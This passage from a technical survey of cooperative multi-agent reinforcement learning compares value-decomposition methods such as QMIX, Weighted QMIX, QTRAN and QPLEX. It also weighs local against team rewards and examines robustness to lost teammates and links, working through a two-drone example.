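The problem arises because each drone's better site depends on where the other one is. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, call such a table nonmonotonic, meaning that an agent's ranking of its own actions changes with what the others do. Agents can still choose correctly when the table is nonmonotonic. Suppose two agents get 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they choose differently. This table is nonmonotonic too, but the best monotonic fit gives 8 to both choosing B and about 1.3 to every other pair of choices, so both agents correctly choose B.

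Limited observations can cause errors even where the true values are monotonic. If an agent cannot distinguish two situations that call for different actions, it will rank its actions wrongly in one of them. The mixing network cannot correct that ranking, even though it receives the global state during training.

### Exploration changes the fit

In real training, agents do not try all joint actions equally often. QMIX learns from stored experience, so it weights each joint action by how often the agents took it.

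Suppose A usually goes to X and B usually goes to Y, but each chooses at random 10 percent of the time. The current split then makes up about 90 percent of the data. In the best additive fit, the current split has a value of 15.96, both at X has 10.76, both at Y has 6.76, and the opposite split has 1.56. The last value is far from the true 16, but the error does little harm because the drones almost never try that combination. A still prefers X and B still prefers Y, so they keep the split and earn 16 when they choose greedily. They also keep it under the best monotonic fit. Under the additive fit, they abandon the split only if they choose at random more than 75 percent of the time.

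VDN can therefore keep a good arrangement that it would not choose from uniform data. Reaching that arrangement is harder, because two drones that both usually go to X can switch to Y together, as independent learners can. Small updates and older stored data dampen these swings.

Concentrated exploration can also preserve a bad arrangement. The two observer drones in the earlier example earn 6 at their solo sites, 3 if only one goes to the joint site, and 20 if both do. If they usually stay at their solo sites and choose at random 10 percent of the time, they visit the joint site together in one trial in 400. The best monotonic fit then assigns the joint visit a value of about 3.4, so both drones stay at their solo sites. With uniform exploration, the best monotonic fit would assign the joint visit its true value of 20.

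Mahajan and colleagues proved that QMIX can settle on suboptimal behaviour in this way early in training. In their example, two agents each choose A, B or C. The reward is 10.4 if both choose A, 0 if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. After the agents had tried every combination equally often, QMIX estimated the value of both choosing A at 6.08 and of both choosing C at 11.87, so the agents chose C and got 10. The loss is only 0.4, but it was not caused by too little exploration.

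They also conclude from a second theorem that, for a fixed training time, more random exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action in games of this kind. Random moves repeatedly pair A with B, and the resulting zeros pull down the estimate for A. The observer drones, by contrast, need more exploration, because they have to visit the joint site together more often to discover that it is worth 20. A designer therefore can't fix QMIX's errors simply by increasing exploration, and the right amount depends on a table of values that the agents are still learning.

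Mahajan and colleagues propose MAVEN, a method in which the agents explore together. At the start of each episode, a separate policy draws a signal that all the agents receive and keep until the end. Each value of the signal has its own monotonic fit, and an extra training term encourages the agents to behave differently under different values. With the two drones, one value could send A to X and B to Y, and another could do the reverse. In a ten-step game where an early choice determines what the agents can reach, QMIX got stuck at a return of 10, while MAVEN learned the best policy, which has a return of 13. However, the agents must receive the signal before they start, and the policy that chooses it needs to know the initial situation.

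### Weighted QMIX

For any task in which agents observe the full situation, some monotonic function leads them to a best joint action. For the drones, it is enough that A ranks X higher and B ranks Y higher. But the function with the smallest squared error may be a different one, because errors on bad joint actions count as much as errors on good ones. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives less weight to errors on joint actions that are unlikely to be best.

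In Rashid and colleagues' main example, two agents again have three actions each. The team gets 8 if both choose action 1, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Rashid and colleagues show a monotonic fit in which the 8 becomes −12 and every other value is correct. The agents then avoid action 1, and the team gets 0.

They present this as the fit that QMIX's objective selects, but its squared error of 20² = 400 is not the smallest possible. A monotonic function can also assign the true value of 8 when both agents choose action 1, and −6 to every other combination. That fit has an error of 288, and with it the agents choose correctly. Training may still end in a bad fit. For example, valuing all five combinations that include action 1 at −8 gives an error of 320, and no small adjustment reduces it. The matrix therefore shows how training can go wrong, but monotonicity does not force the mistake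 here, whereas it does with the two drones under uniform exploration.

Weighted QMIX sets its weights by one of two rules. The central weighting gives full weight to the joint action with the highest estimated value and a smaller weight α to the rest. The optimistic weighting gives full weight to any joint action whose value is currently underestimated, since it might be the best. In the matrix example, a central weighting with α = 0.1 reduces the error of the correct fit from 288 to 28.8, while the fit that values the 8 at −12 still has an error of 400.

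Rashid and colleagues state that with a small enough α, both rules recover the best joint action for any table of values. The two-drone example is an exception. If both splits have full weight and the other joint actions have a weight of 0.1, the best monotonic fit assigns a value of about 15.7 to each split and to sending both drones to X. Each drone still has a higher Q-value for X, so both go there, and reducing α further does not change this. The proof does not account for ties between the highest fitted values. The exception depends on the two splits being worth nearly the same. If A at X and B at Y were worth 18 and the opposite split were still worth 16, a central weighting with α = 0.1 would recover the better split.

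Even without ties, the α used in the proof is impractically small for large teams. For ten agents with seven actions each, it is below one in 280 million. A larger value may work. In their experiments, Rashid and colleagues used 0.1 for a hunting task and 0.5 or 0.75 for StarCraft, and they found that performance dropped considerably when α was too low.

The hunting task had eight agents and a penalty of 2 whenever one tried to catch prey alone. QMIX never learned to earn a positive return, but both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task. They also coped better than QMIX with long periods of random exploration on several StarCraft maps. But on the map "corridor", QMIX with extra exploration was at first the only method to win any battles. Weighted QMIX won some only after the researchers changed its architecture.

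That architecture includes a second network, which estimates the team's Q-value without the monotonic restriction and supplies the learning targets. Training therefore takes more computation and can fail in more ways. On the hunting task, the method failed when either the weights or the second network was missing.

### QTRAN, QPLEX and pairwise terms

QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns an unrestricted estimate of the team's Q-value, but the agents choose actions from a VDN-style sum. After a correction that depends on the situation, the sum must equal the unrestricted estimate for the joint action the agents choose and be at least as high for every other joint action, so it can overestimate bad ones. In the matrix with the 8, each agent can have a value of 4 for action 1 and 0 for the others. The sum is then 8 if both agents choose action 1, 4 if only one does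 and 0 if neither does, while the true values are 8, −12 and 0. These sums satisfy the conditions and lead the agents to the right choice.

QTRAN's conditions hold for the two drones only if each drone values X and Y equally, because both splits are worth 16 and the drones' values must sum to 16 for each split. The drones then need some other way to break the tie.

QTRAN's main drawback is that its exact conditions cover every joint action, so their number grows exponentially with the size of the team. In practice, the algorithm replaces them with penalties, which are hard to optimise. QTRAN solved the hunting task, though more slowly than Weighted QMIX. In the StarCraft tests by Rashid and colleagues, however, it barely beat independent Q-learning on relatively easy maps.

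QPLEX, from 2020, changes the formula for the total. For each agent, let Vᵢ be its highest Q-value and let Aᵢ be the Q-value of its chosen action minus Vᵢ. Aᵢ is zero for the agent's preferred action and negative for the others. The total is

Q_tot = Σ (Vᵢ + λᵢ Aᵢ)

where each λᵢ is positive and can depend on the whole joint action. When all the agents take their preferred actions, every Aᵢ is zero and the total is at its highest, so IGM holds. For other joint actions, the λᵢ can make the total fall by a lot or hardly at all.

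This is flexible enough for the drones. Suppose A prefers X and B prefers Y, the two Vᵢ add up to 16, and each drone's Aᵢ is −1 at the site it doesn't prefer. If both go to X, B's λ is 6 and the total is 10. If both go to Y, A's λ is 10 and the total is 6. If A goes to Y and B goes to X, both λ can be close to zero, so the total is almost 16. Every total is right or nearly right, and the drones split up.

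QPLEX can represent any Q-values that satisfy IGM if it is given each agent's history. Common implementations leave out the histories and calculate the λᵢ from the global state and the actions, so they can represent fewer of these Q-values when agents see only part of the situation. QPLEX also needs more networks than QMIX, and it may not learn the right values even when it can represent them. It failed the hunting task in Rashid and colleagues' comparison, though it has done well on other benchmarks.

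More recent work instead gives up the requirement that each agent can choose its action separately. *PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) arranges the agents in a ring and learns one term for each neighbouring pair. In its example of cars at a crossroads, going is good for any one car but disastrous if two go at once. Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent this, but a term for the pair of cars can. A pairwise term can also represent the two drones' table exactly. COSAC gained from pairwise terms for the same reason in the odd-or-even number game.

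An agent in PairVDN can't choose its action by itself, because each action appears in two terms. An algorithm has to find the best joint action from all the agents' observations. The number of steps is proportional to the number of agents times the cube of the number of actions, which comes to a few thousand for ten agents with seven actions. One computer can do this quickly, but drones that can't communicate in flight can't share the observations the algorithm needs.

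The experimental support for PairVDN is thin so far. Buzzard tested it on 16 simulated boxes that earned reward by climbing on one another to build a tower. In the longer episodes, PairVDN reached an average height of 1.27 with boxes that could rotate and 1.29 with boxes that could not, compared with 1.24 and 1.26 for VDN. These gaps are about as large as the standard deviation between episodes. All the methods did badly on two other tasks, which Buzzard attributes largely to the simple networks he used.

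### A Q-value is not a contribution

Many sets of Q-values can give the same team total, so an agent's learned Q-value can't be read as its share of the team's result, even in VDN, where the values add up to the total. In the additive fit for the drones, A and B can each have 7 for X and 5 for Y. A could equally have 107 and 105, and B −93 and −95. The totals are still 14, 12, 12 and 10, so the training error is the same, and both drones make the same choices.

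Sunehag and colleagues do not require VDN's individual values to be Q-values for any particular reward. Rashid and colleagues similarly say that these values are, strictly speaking, utilities, because only the total value estimates an expected return.

In VDN, the gap between one agent's values for two actions is more informative, because adding a constant to both leaves it unchanged. But the gap still depends on the data. B's value for Y is 2 lower than for X under uniform exploration, but 5.2 higher when exploration is concentrated on the split with A at X. The task is the same in both cases, and when A is at X, B's move from X to Y adds 6.

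In QMIX, even these gaps have no fixed scale. Multiplying all of A's Q-values by ten and dividing the mixing weights applied to them by ten leaves every total unchanged. An agent chooses its action by the order of its own Q-values, and comparing their size with another agent's is meaningless.

VDN and QMIX learn values that are useful for choosing actions, but very different divisions of the credit can lead to the same choices. An engineer who wants to know which drone contributes least, perhaps to decide which one to withdraw, therefore cannot get the answer from these networks. A difference reward measures a drone's contribution directly, as does rerunning the mission in a simulator without the drone. COMA's estimates are also easier to interpret, because they compare one agent's actions in units of the team's reward.

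## How much alignment can be traded for a clearer signal

Suppose a drone can cover site X, worth 10, or site Y, worth 6, and finds a teammate already at X in a tenth of its missions. Choosing at random adds 7.5 to the team's score on average. The local reward P trains the drone to go to X every time, which adds 9. With enough training, an aligned reward teaches it to make the right choice in every mission, which adds 9.6. But P does better if noise in the aligned reward keeps the drone's average below 9, about 70 percent of the way from 7.5 to 9.6, when training stops.

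If the teammate is at X in half the missions, training on P is worse than no training. An agent trained on P always goes to X, which adds 5 on average, while an untrained agent that chooses at random adds 5.5. Making the right choice in every mission adds 8. Training on P beats random choice only if the teammate is at X in fewer than 40 percent of missions.

Bagnell and Ng's bound, the main theoretical argument for local rewards, concerns how long a team may take to learn from a noisy shared score. It doesn't cover how much a team loses by learning quickly from a misaligned reward. The best evidence on that loss comes from experiments that change the reward and keep the task the same.

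### Thirty rovers on fixed and changing maps

*Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) makes such a comparison with thirty simulated rovers, which drive across a plane to observe points of interest with different values. The rovers do not always move as intended. The team reward counts only the closest observation of each point, so a second rover at the same point adds little or nothing. The rovers trained for 200 episodes in each of thirty trials, on a fixed map and on changing maps.

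Agogino and Tumer compared four rewards:

- the team reward G
- the local reward P, which credits a rover for every point it observes, even if a teammate was closer
- the exact difference reward, which needs the positions of all the other rovers
- an approximate difference reward, which used about 3 percent of the information on the other rovers' positions

On the fixed map, the approximate difference reward beat the exact one. Information about teammates makes a difference reward aligned, but it also lets their movements change the reward. Without this information, the reward is calculated as if the rover were alone, which makes it the same as P. With a little information, it falls between P and the exact difference reward. It credits a rover for some points that teammates have already covered, which lowers its factoredness, but most teammates' movements no longer affect it, which raises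 its learnability. Within 200 episodes, the gain in learnability outweighed the loss of factoredness.

On the changing maps, rovers trained on the local reward got worse as they learned. The two-drone example shows how this can happen. Drones that choose at random average 12, while drones fully trained on P get 10. P ranks B's sites wrongly only when A is at X, which is half the time while A chooses at random and all the time once A has learned to go there. If we weight each comparison by how often it occurs, P's factoredness falls from one half to zero during training. Similarly, rovers that get better at finding valuable points meet more teammates there.

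The reward can be less aligned on the fixed map because it mainly needs to rank actions correctly near the arrangement where the team settles. When the map keeps changing, no arrangement lasts, so the reward has to rank actions correctly in many more situations.

Researchers still use the rover task, but often in a harder form. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a version in which several rovers must observe a point together and the team receives its reward only at the end of an episode. The 2008 results may not hold for this version, because a rover alone at such a point gets a difference reward of zero, however valuable the point is.

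### Foraging with shared and unshared credit

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* makes a similar comparison with modern deep-learning methods. In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid collecting food. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their combined level is at least the item's. In the standard version, each agent receives a local reward based on how much it contributed.

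Local rewards outperformed the team reward in all three standard scenarios. In the scenario with three agents and four items of food on a 15-by-15 grid, every method that used the team reward struggled because rewards were rare. In the scenario with four agents and three items, MAPPO eventually found the best policy with the team reward, but it took longer and its results varied more than with local rewards. QMIX failed to learn effectively in that scenario.

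The paper then tested three further scenarios in which every item needs at least two agents, but only the agent with the highest level receives a local reward. The team reward is unchanged. With local rewards, every algorithm failed in the two scenarios with only two agents. Adding a third agent in the last scenario helped most of the algorithms.

Suppose A has level 2, B has level 1, and A is waiting at an item worth 1 that they can only collect together. Under a rule that splits the reward by level, B gets one third for joining A and nothing for staying away, so its local reward agrees with G. Under the winner-take-all rule, B gets nothing either way. Its local reward then contains no information about whether B should help, so that reward is no clearer than the team's. In these scenarios, the agents therefore lost alignment without gaining a clearer signal.

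The StarCraft results are more mixed. The paper used SMAClite, an open-source version of the benchmark that can credit damage to the unit that caused it. A kill earns a large reward, so local rewards can encourage units to "steal" kills from teammates. On the map where 25 units face 30, MAPPO did better with the team reward than with local rewards. We would expect the opposite for such a large team from the counting argument, though that argument describes a worst case.

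On the map "corridor", MAPPO did better with local rewards, but this may be due more to tuning than to the rewards. The paper attributes MAPPO's unstable learning to poorly suited settings, and MAPPO's earlier results on this map also depended heavily on its implementation. QMIX, which used the team reward, did well on all six maps.

### Keeping rewards separate without ignoring teammates

The same paper proposes a way to avoid the trade. Its method keeps the agents' rewards separate and uses a dependence graph to record which agents can affect which others. When it updates an agent's policy, it counts that agent's own rewards and each teammate's rewards from the moment the agent's action could first have affected that teammate.

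Suppose a scout's report takes five steps to reach a survey drone. The survey drone's rewards during those five steps can't depend on the report, so the method leaves them out of the scout's credit and counts the later ones. If the graph is correct, the scout's update has the same expected value as under the team reward, but less noise.

The reduction in samples depends on how closely the agents interact. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples falls by a factor of N if N agents never affect one another, but it doesn't fall if every agent affects every other at once. Difference rewards have the same limitation.

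The graph is usually unknown beforehand, so the method has to estimate it. It trains one network to predict B's action from B's situation, and another that also receives A's situation before and after that action. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty about B's action by more than 10 percent, the method records that B affects A. On the six foraging scenarios, the learned graphs gave the following scores, each an average over the middle half of the results.

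| Algorithm | Team reward | Local reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

IPPO performed about equally well overall with team and local rewards, but the standard and winner-take-all scenarios gave opposite results. The dependence graph remained competitive in both. In foraging, the learned graphs did almost as well as a hand-written rule that connected agents within two squares of each other.

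The method did not improve results in StarCraft. It assumes that an agent's own observations reveal who can affect it next, but the paper concedes that this is often false. For example, an agent just out of view can move into view. If the method misses a connection, it removes most of a teammate's later rewards from an agent's credit, keeping only 5 percent of their weight as a precaution. This brings back the misalignment of a local reward. The method also needs a separate reward for each agent, and many tasks supply only the team's score.

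### Learned shaping without a central critic

Akella (2025) reaches a much broader conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*. In his method, DMARL-RSA, each agent learns its own shaping reward from what it observes. He tested it on Simple Spread, in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, and ran 5,000 episodes of 25 steps with three random seeds.

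| Method | Shaping | Score | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Fixed bonuses | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| IPPO | Fixed bonuses | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| DMARL-RSA | Learned by each agent | −24.20 | 0.89 |

The method with by far the best score covered the fewest landmarks. Akella calls this a coordination paradox and suggests that the decentralised agents greedily chase the nearest landmark, while MAPPO's agents take up positions that reduce the total distance. But his formula for the score subtracts each agent's distance to its nearest landmark, along with collision penalties, so chasing the nearest landmark is a good way to raise the distance part of the score.

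The environment's own reward also cannot be above zero, so MAPPO's positive score must include bonuses. According to the text, all three methods received the same fixed bonuses, but the list of settings omits them for DMARL-RSA, so the scores may not be comparable. MAPPO also had a higher learning rate and more updates per batch. The reported effect size for the gap between MAPPO and DMARL-RSA is 2.84, but the reported means and standard deviations imply about 42.

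Under each of the three methods, agents covered less than one landmark on average, although the task is not that hard. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that QMIX succeeded in 74.4 percent of Simple Spread episodes with the team reward and no shaping. QMIX's replay memory alone held 5,000 episodes, as many as Akella's agents trained on in total, so his agents may have stopped training long before they learned the task.

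Akella's "Fundamental Limitation Theorem" correctly states that even the best individual shaping need not lead agents to the team's best outcome, as the two drones trained on P show. But the proof is only a sketch, and it ends with the stronger claim that rewards based on local information cannot recover good coordination. The earlier example, in which A is rewarded only for covering X and B only for covering Y, disproves that claim, so the obstacle is finding good local rewards.

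The experiment shows only that learned shaping did no better than fixed bonuses in one task, with one network design and little training. MAPPO and IPPO used the same rewards, so MAPPO's lead is not evidence about rewards.

Keddouri and colleagues give a better idea of how much shaping can add. In their system, a language model turns an instruction such as "avoid collisions" into weights on five hand-written measures, and the weighted sum is the shaping potential. In level-based foraging, QMIX succeeded 0.1 percent of the time without shaping and 95.9 percent with weights that changed smoothly. In a small StarCraft battle, QMIX already won 98.8 percent of the time without shaping, so shaping could add little. On Simple Spread, smoothly changing weights raised success from 74.4 to 86.7 percent.

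Letting the weights change freely on Simple Spread cut success to 15.2 percent. The shaping term was only about 5 percent of the size of the main reward, so it did not simply outweigh the team's objective. Potential-based shaping relies on terms that cancel, and they stop cancelling when the potential changes between steps. QMIX also learns from stored experience, which still contains rewards calculated with old weights. Devlin and Kudenko had extended the guarantee to changing potentials, but according to Keddouri and colleagues, the extended guarantee holds only for agents that learn from fresh experience.

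### Which conflicts are costly

In these comparisons, misalignment does the most harm where one agent's gain removes another's. Two rovers at the same point both collect local reward for work the team needed only once. In winner-take-all foraging, the stronger agent gets the reward and the weaker one, whose help was essential, gets nothing. Local rewards did best in standard foraging, where every agent that helps collect an item gets some credit.

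Language-model teams can have a similar conflict. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small models on two tasks, with either a team reward or a reward for each agent's own success. In one task, each agent holds a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full list in order. Writing a message uses tokens, which lowers the reward for success, and an agent's own number is useful only to its teammates. Teams with individual rewards failed at this task. In the other task, the agents search separate copies of a maze for the same exit. Each agent can find it alone, but sharing discoveries makes the search more efficient.

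Taking reward from a teammate doesn't always hurt the team, however. When one StarCraft unit steals a kill, the enemy still dies and the team may lose nothing. When drone B joins A at X, nobody covers Y, so the team loses Y's value. The degree of factoredness misses this difference because it counts disagreements without measuring their size. If Y is worth 1, P has a factoredness of one half and the drones lose 1 point out of a possible 11. If Y is worth 9, the factoredness is still one half, but they lose 9 points out of 19.

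Some misalignment may therefore do little harm. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) trained agents that choose their own goals, some of which need two agents. Agents that always had the same goal scored 0.917, those whose goals matched half the time scored 0.913, and those that chose independently scored 0.828. Matching goals half the time therefore gave nearly all the benefit of always matching them, although alignment here means having the same goal as a teammate, not factoredness.

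A narrower reward can even raise the whole population's result. In a task called Cleanup, agents harvest apples that grow only if some agents clean a river. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) reports that agents rewarded for their own sub-team's results earned more for the whole population than agents rewarded for everyone's results. The gain may come from reduced noise, since a sub-team's reward includes fewer other agents' results, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

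### Testing alignment before training

A designer could check a reward for harmful conflicts with the team's objective before training begins. The method in Agogino and Tumer's rover study samples situations, changes one rover's part in them, and calculates the factoredness and learnability of each candidate reward without running a learning algorithm. They report that on the changing maps, it picked good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations did.

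No such measurement appears to have been published for modern deep-learning tasks such as StarCraft. The foraging paper, for example, compares rewards only by training agents on them. Several recent measures are related but test something different.

- *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) measures "incentive alignment" as the average correlation between the agents' shaping rewards over an episode. If both drones received the sum of their local rewards, the correlation would be perfect, yet both would still go to X. The measure can detect agents whose rewards pull against each other, but not agents whose rewards all point away from G.
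- *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* estimates its worst-case gap between the split reward and the whole task's reward by taking the largest gap in a sample of trials. The paper describes this as an upper bound. But a sample can miss the worst case, so the result is a lower bound, and a small value doesn't rule out a serious conflict.
- *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares how a reward and a person rank the same pieces of behaviour. The score is based on Kendall's tau, which rises with each pair they rank the same way and falls with each pair they rank differently.

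The last of these could be adapted for teams, since it can also compare two rewards. A designer would compare an agent's reward with G, using only pairs of trials in which only that agent behaves differently. If there are no ties, the score is 2F − 1, where F is the degree of factoredness. Drone B's local reward therefore scores 0.

In a simulator, the test would take little compute compared with training. The designer would pause a battle, continue it twice, giving one unit a different action each time, and record how that unit's reward and G differ between the two runs. A thousand such comparisons would estimate factoredness to within about 3 percentage points. Both runs should use the same random draws where possible, because chance differences in the outcome can push the estimate towards one half.

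The choice of situations matters more than their number. Untrained agents rarely crowd onto the best site, so a test that covers only the situations they reach would miss most of the conflicts that appear later, as with the rovers that got worse as they learned. The designer would have to repeat the test with partly trained agents and record how much G falls each time the local and team rewards disagree.

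## Whether cooperation survives lost teammates, lost links and new conditions

Agents that learn to work well together in training can end up with roles that make sense only while the rest of the team is there. Under the team reward G, for example, drone B learns to cover site Y because A covers X. If A crashes during a mission and B can't tell, B still goes to Y and the team gets 6. Drones trained on the local reward P would both have headed for X, and the survivor would have earned 10.

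After A crashes, B's reward is 10 at X and 6 at Y, whether it is the team, local or difference reward. All three favour X, so the crash doesn't make B's reward misaligned. But B learned its policy in missions where A was at X, and the crash doesn't change that policy.

| What the drones learned | Both working | A crashes | B crashes | Fog hides X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A covers X, B covers Y (under G) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
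| Both cover X (under P) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If one drone crashes, and it is equally likely to be A or B, splitting the drones averages 8 and sending both to X gets 10. Splitting is still the better plan overall unless a drone crashes in more than 75 percent of missions. A second drone at X doesn't help if the site itself becomes useless. Local rewards therefore hold up better under some changes and worse under others. On changing maps, the rovers trained on P got worse as they learned.

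If B can observe the crash, it can learn to cover Y while A is flying and X when A is gone. Adding crashes to training without letting B observe them changes much less. If A crashes in a fraction q of training missions, B averages 10 at X and 16 − 10q at Y, so it learns to go to X only when q is above 60 percent. Below 60 percent, Y is the better choice if B can't tell whether A has crashed.

Few studies compare local and team rewards when teammates or links are lost or conditions change. No published experiment appears to train the same learning agents on each reward, remove a teammate, and compare the results. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that individual rewards did better than shared ones at all five task densities it tested. But it attributes the advantage to a clearer signal and faster learning, so the result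 is evidence about how easily drones learn from each reward, not about how they cope with losing teammates or links.

### Losing a teammate during a mission

Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained teams of one to eight simulated drones to collect data from ground sensors. All the drones received the same reward, which was 10 for each newly collected sensor and a small penalty for any step in which no new sensor was collected. Failed drones disappeared from the survivors' observations immediately, so those observations always showed which teammates remained.

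Lamenza and colleagues trained a policy without any drone failures. It completed 99.6 percent of missions when no drones failed, and 99.7 percent when each drone had a 0.2 percent chance of failing at every step. Missions averaged about 31 seconds either way. Adding failures to training did not consistently help, and one policy trained that way took about 5 seconds longer. That difference may be due to chance, because they trained only one policy per condition.

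A failure rate of 0.2 percent per step is mild, since a drone lasts 500 steps on average. In a harder test, teams started with five drones and the failure rate went as high as 100 percent, which left a single drone after the first step. The policy trained on varied team sizes kept a high success rate. A policy trained only on teams of five did much worse as failures became more common, even though its drones could see that their teammates were gone. Like drone B, they needed practice in smaller teams as well as information about their teammates.

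Training can accidentally give drones too little practice in small teams. Each drone adds its own experience to the training data, so if team sizes from one to eight are equally common and missions are equally long, lone drones supply only one thirty-sixth of the data. Lamenza and colleagues corrected for this by choosing small teams more often, which raised the success rate of lone drones by 9.7 percentage points.

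In a real swarm, the surviving members may have to infer that a teammate is lost because its messages stop. *United We Stand* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) simulated 20 underwater vehicles collecting data from 200 sensors. The vehicles planned their paths during the mission instead of learning a policy beforehand, and a vehicle that failed also lost the data it had collected. Waiting for up to five missed messages before treating a teammate as lost did not noticeably hurt performance, but waiting longer did, because the survivors adapted too late.

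How long to wait depends on how bad each mistake would be. B's threshold is the same as in training, so it should move to X only if a crash is more than 60 percent likely given the silence.

Nguyen and colleagues also compare planning by difference reward with planning by team reward. They prove that if extra coverage has diminishing returns, a survivor's difference reward never falls when teammates fail, and may rise. For example, suppose A is at X while B and a third drone, C, are both at Y. B's difference reward is 0, because C would cover Y without it. If A and C fail, the team's score falls from 16 to 6, but B's difference reward rises to 6.

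The difference reward still ranks B's choices correctly, since moving to X would now earn B 10. The risk is that a planner whose current path now scores higher than before won't search for another. Nguyen and colleagues' method uses the team reward, and it collected more than the alternatives even when half the vehicles failed. But they argue that changing the reward is not enough by itself. The team reward becomes noisy when each vehicle has to guess its teammates' plans, so their method also makes the vehicles agree on a set of paths to plan around.

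### Faulty teammates and noisy sensors

A teammate that malfunctions can be harder to deal with than one that disappears. If A is hovering over X with a broken camera, B may see A in its usual place and have no reason to leave Y. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) prepares agents for this by adding two opponents to training. One chooses which agent fails and when, and the other makes the faulty agent act randomly or as harmfully as possible. The paper reports gains of up to 44.6 percent in level-based foraging and 116.7 percent in StarCraft.

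Some fault experiments use mixed rewards but don't compare them with other rewards. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent receives four individual reward terms, plus a team reward when any agent completes the task. In one scenario, an enemy disables a patrolling agent, and the other two have to find the disabled agent and start a pursuit. The experiments compare learning methods under these faults.

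Preparing agents for one kind of disturbance may not help them with another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. They tested 13 disturbances, including noise in agents' observations, interference with their actions, and changes in the environment. Policies that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

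All of these agents trained on a shared reward. Their performance in undisturbed conditions was a useful guide to their performance under mild disturbances, but became less useful as the disturbances grew. Li and colleagues also found that giving all agents the same network can make a team less robust, although it had helped with lazy agents in Sunehag and colleagues' maze tasks.

### Losing the link

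Teams perform better after losing communication if their agents depend less on one another's messages. *Planning Not to Talk* (2022) describes a planning method that reduces how strongly agents' actions depend on one another. Its teams did nearly as well as a standard team while communication worked. When communication was lost, they maintained their performance, while the standard team's fell by 20 percent.

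The drones can achieve the same independence with a fixed assignment, in which A always takes X and B always takes Y, so they need no messages. However, B then stays at Y even after A crashes. A plan that withstands a lost link can therefore fail after a lost teammate, so a designer has to test for both.

How much a lost link matters also depends on what the messages are for.

- *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested groups of four robots that had trained with working links. They still reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75 percent of an episode, but did worse at 95 percent.
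- In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), agents trained with MADDPG, an older method that uses a central critic, relied on messages to work together. Every kind of link constraint significantly reduced their performance.
- Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, found that agents combining their views of a scene were immune to lost packets but made corrupted data worse. In a navigation task with 80 percent packet loss, sending messages redundantly more than doubled performance.

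Some teams do better with less communication. *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) trained 25 simulated drones to reach a defended target while cutting more and more of their links. In tests, their success rate rose from 35 percent with all links working to 62 percent with three quarters of them cut. For drones trained without cuts, it rose from 27 to 35 percent. But the standard deviation across the five training runs was about 30 points, and a simple hand-written controller succeeded every time at every level of loss. The learned teams were poor at the task to begin with, so this is weak evidence that losing links would help a competent team.

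Lamenza and colleagues found something similar when they limited what each drone could observe. Teams of three finished in 47.0 seconds on average when each drone could see only its nearest teammate, compared with 84.5 seconds when it could see both. The advantage of seeing less disappeared in teams of nine or more.

The most direct comparison of team and difference rewards after a lost link is theoretical. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies agents that keep adjusting their actions in the field to increase their own rewards. One agent can no longer see what one teammate is doing. It still knows what it would earn for each action the teammate might take, but it has to replace these values with a single guess at its reward, such as the highest, the lowest or the average.

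They prove that with difference rewards, this one lost link can make the team's outcome arbitrarily bad whichever of these guesses the agent uses, even if the hidden teammate has only a tiny effect on the agent's reward. If the agent instead receives the team reward and uses the highest value as its guess, the best joint action remains a Nash equilibrium and no new equilibria appear. A difference reward ranks an agent's own actions correctly, but the subtraction that removes noise can also remove information about the team's overall performance that the agent needs when a link fails.

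The team reward's advantage is limited, because agents that sometimes choose worse actions at random, as many learning methods require, can settle on an arbitrarily bad outcome under it too. These proofs show that bad cases exist but not how common they are. The two drones, for example, can cope with one lost link. If B can't see A but A can still see B, A takes the other site. If neither can see the other and both use averages, both go to X and the team gets 10.

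Brown and colleagues also found a case where losing more links helps. If a teammate has little effect on the team reward, and every other agent loses its link to that teammate and assumes the best about it, the team loses little. They suggest studying this further but caution against treating it as design advice.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

If a drone that learned to cover Y joins a drone that learned the same role in a different team, both go to Y and the team gets 6, although each drone's original team got 16. If drones from many such teams pair up at random, and half of them learned each role, the pairs average 12. Any two drones trained on the local reward get 10, so the team-trained drones do better on average but worse in a quarter of pairings.

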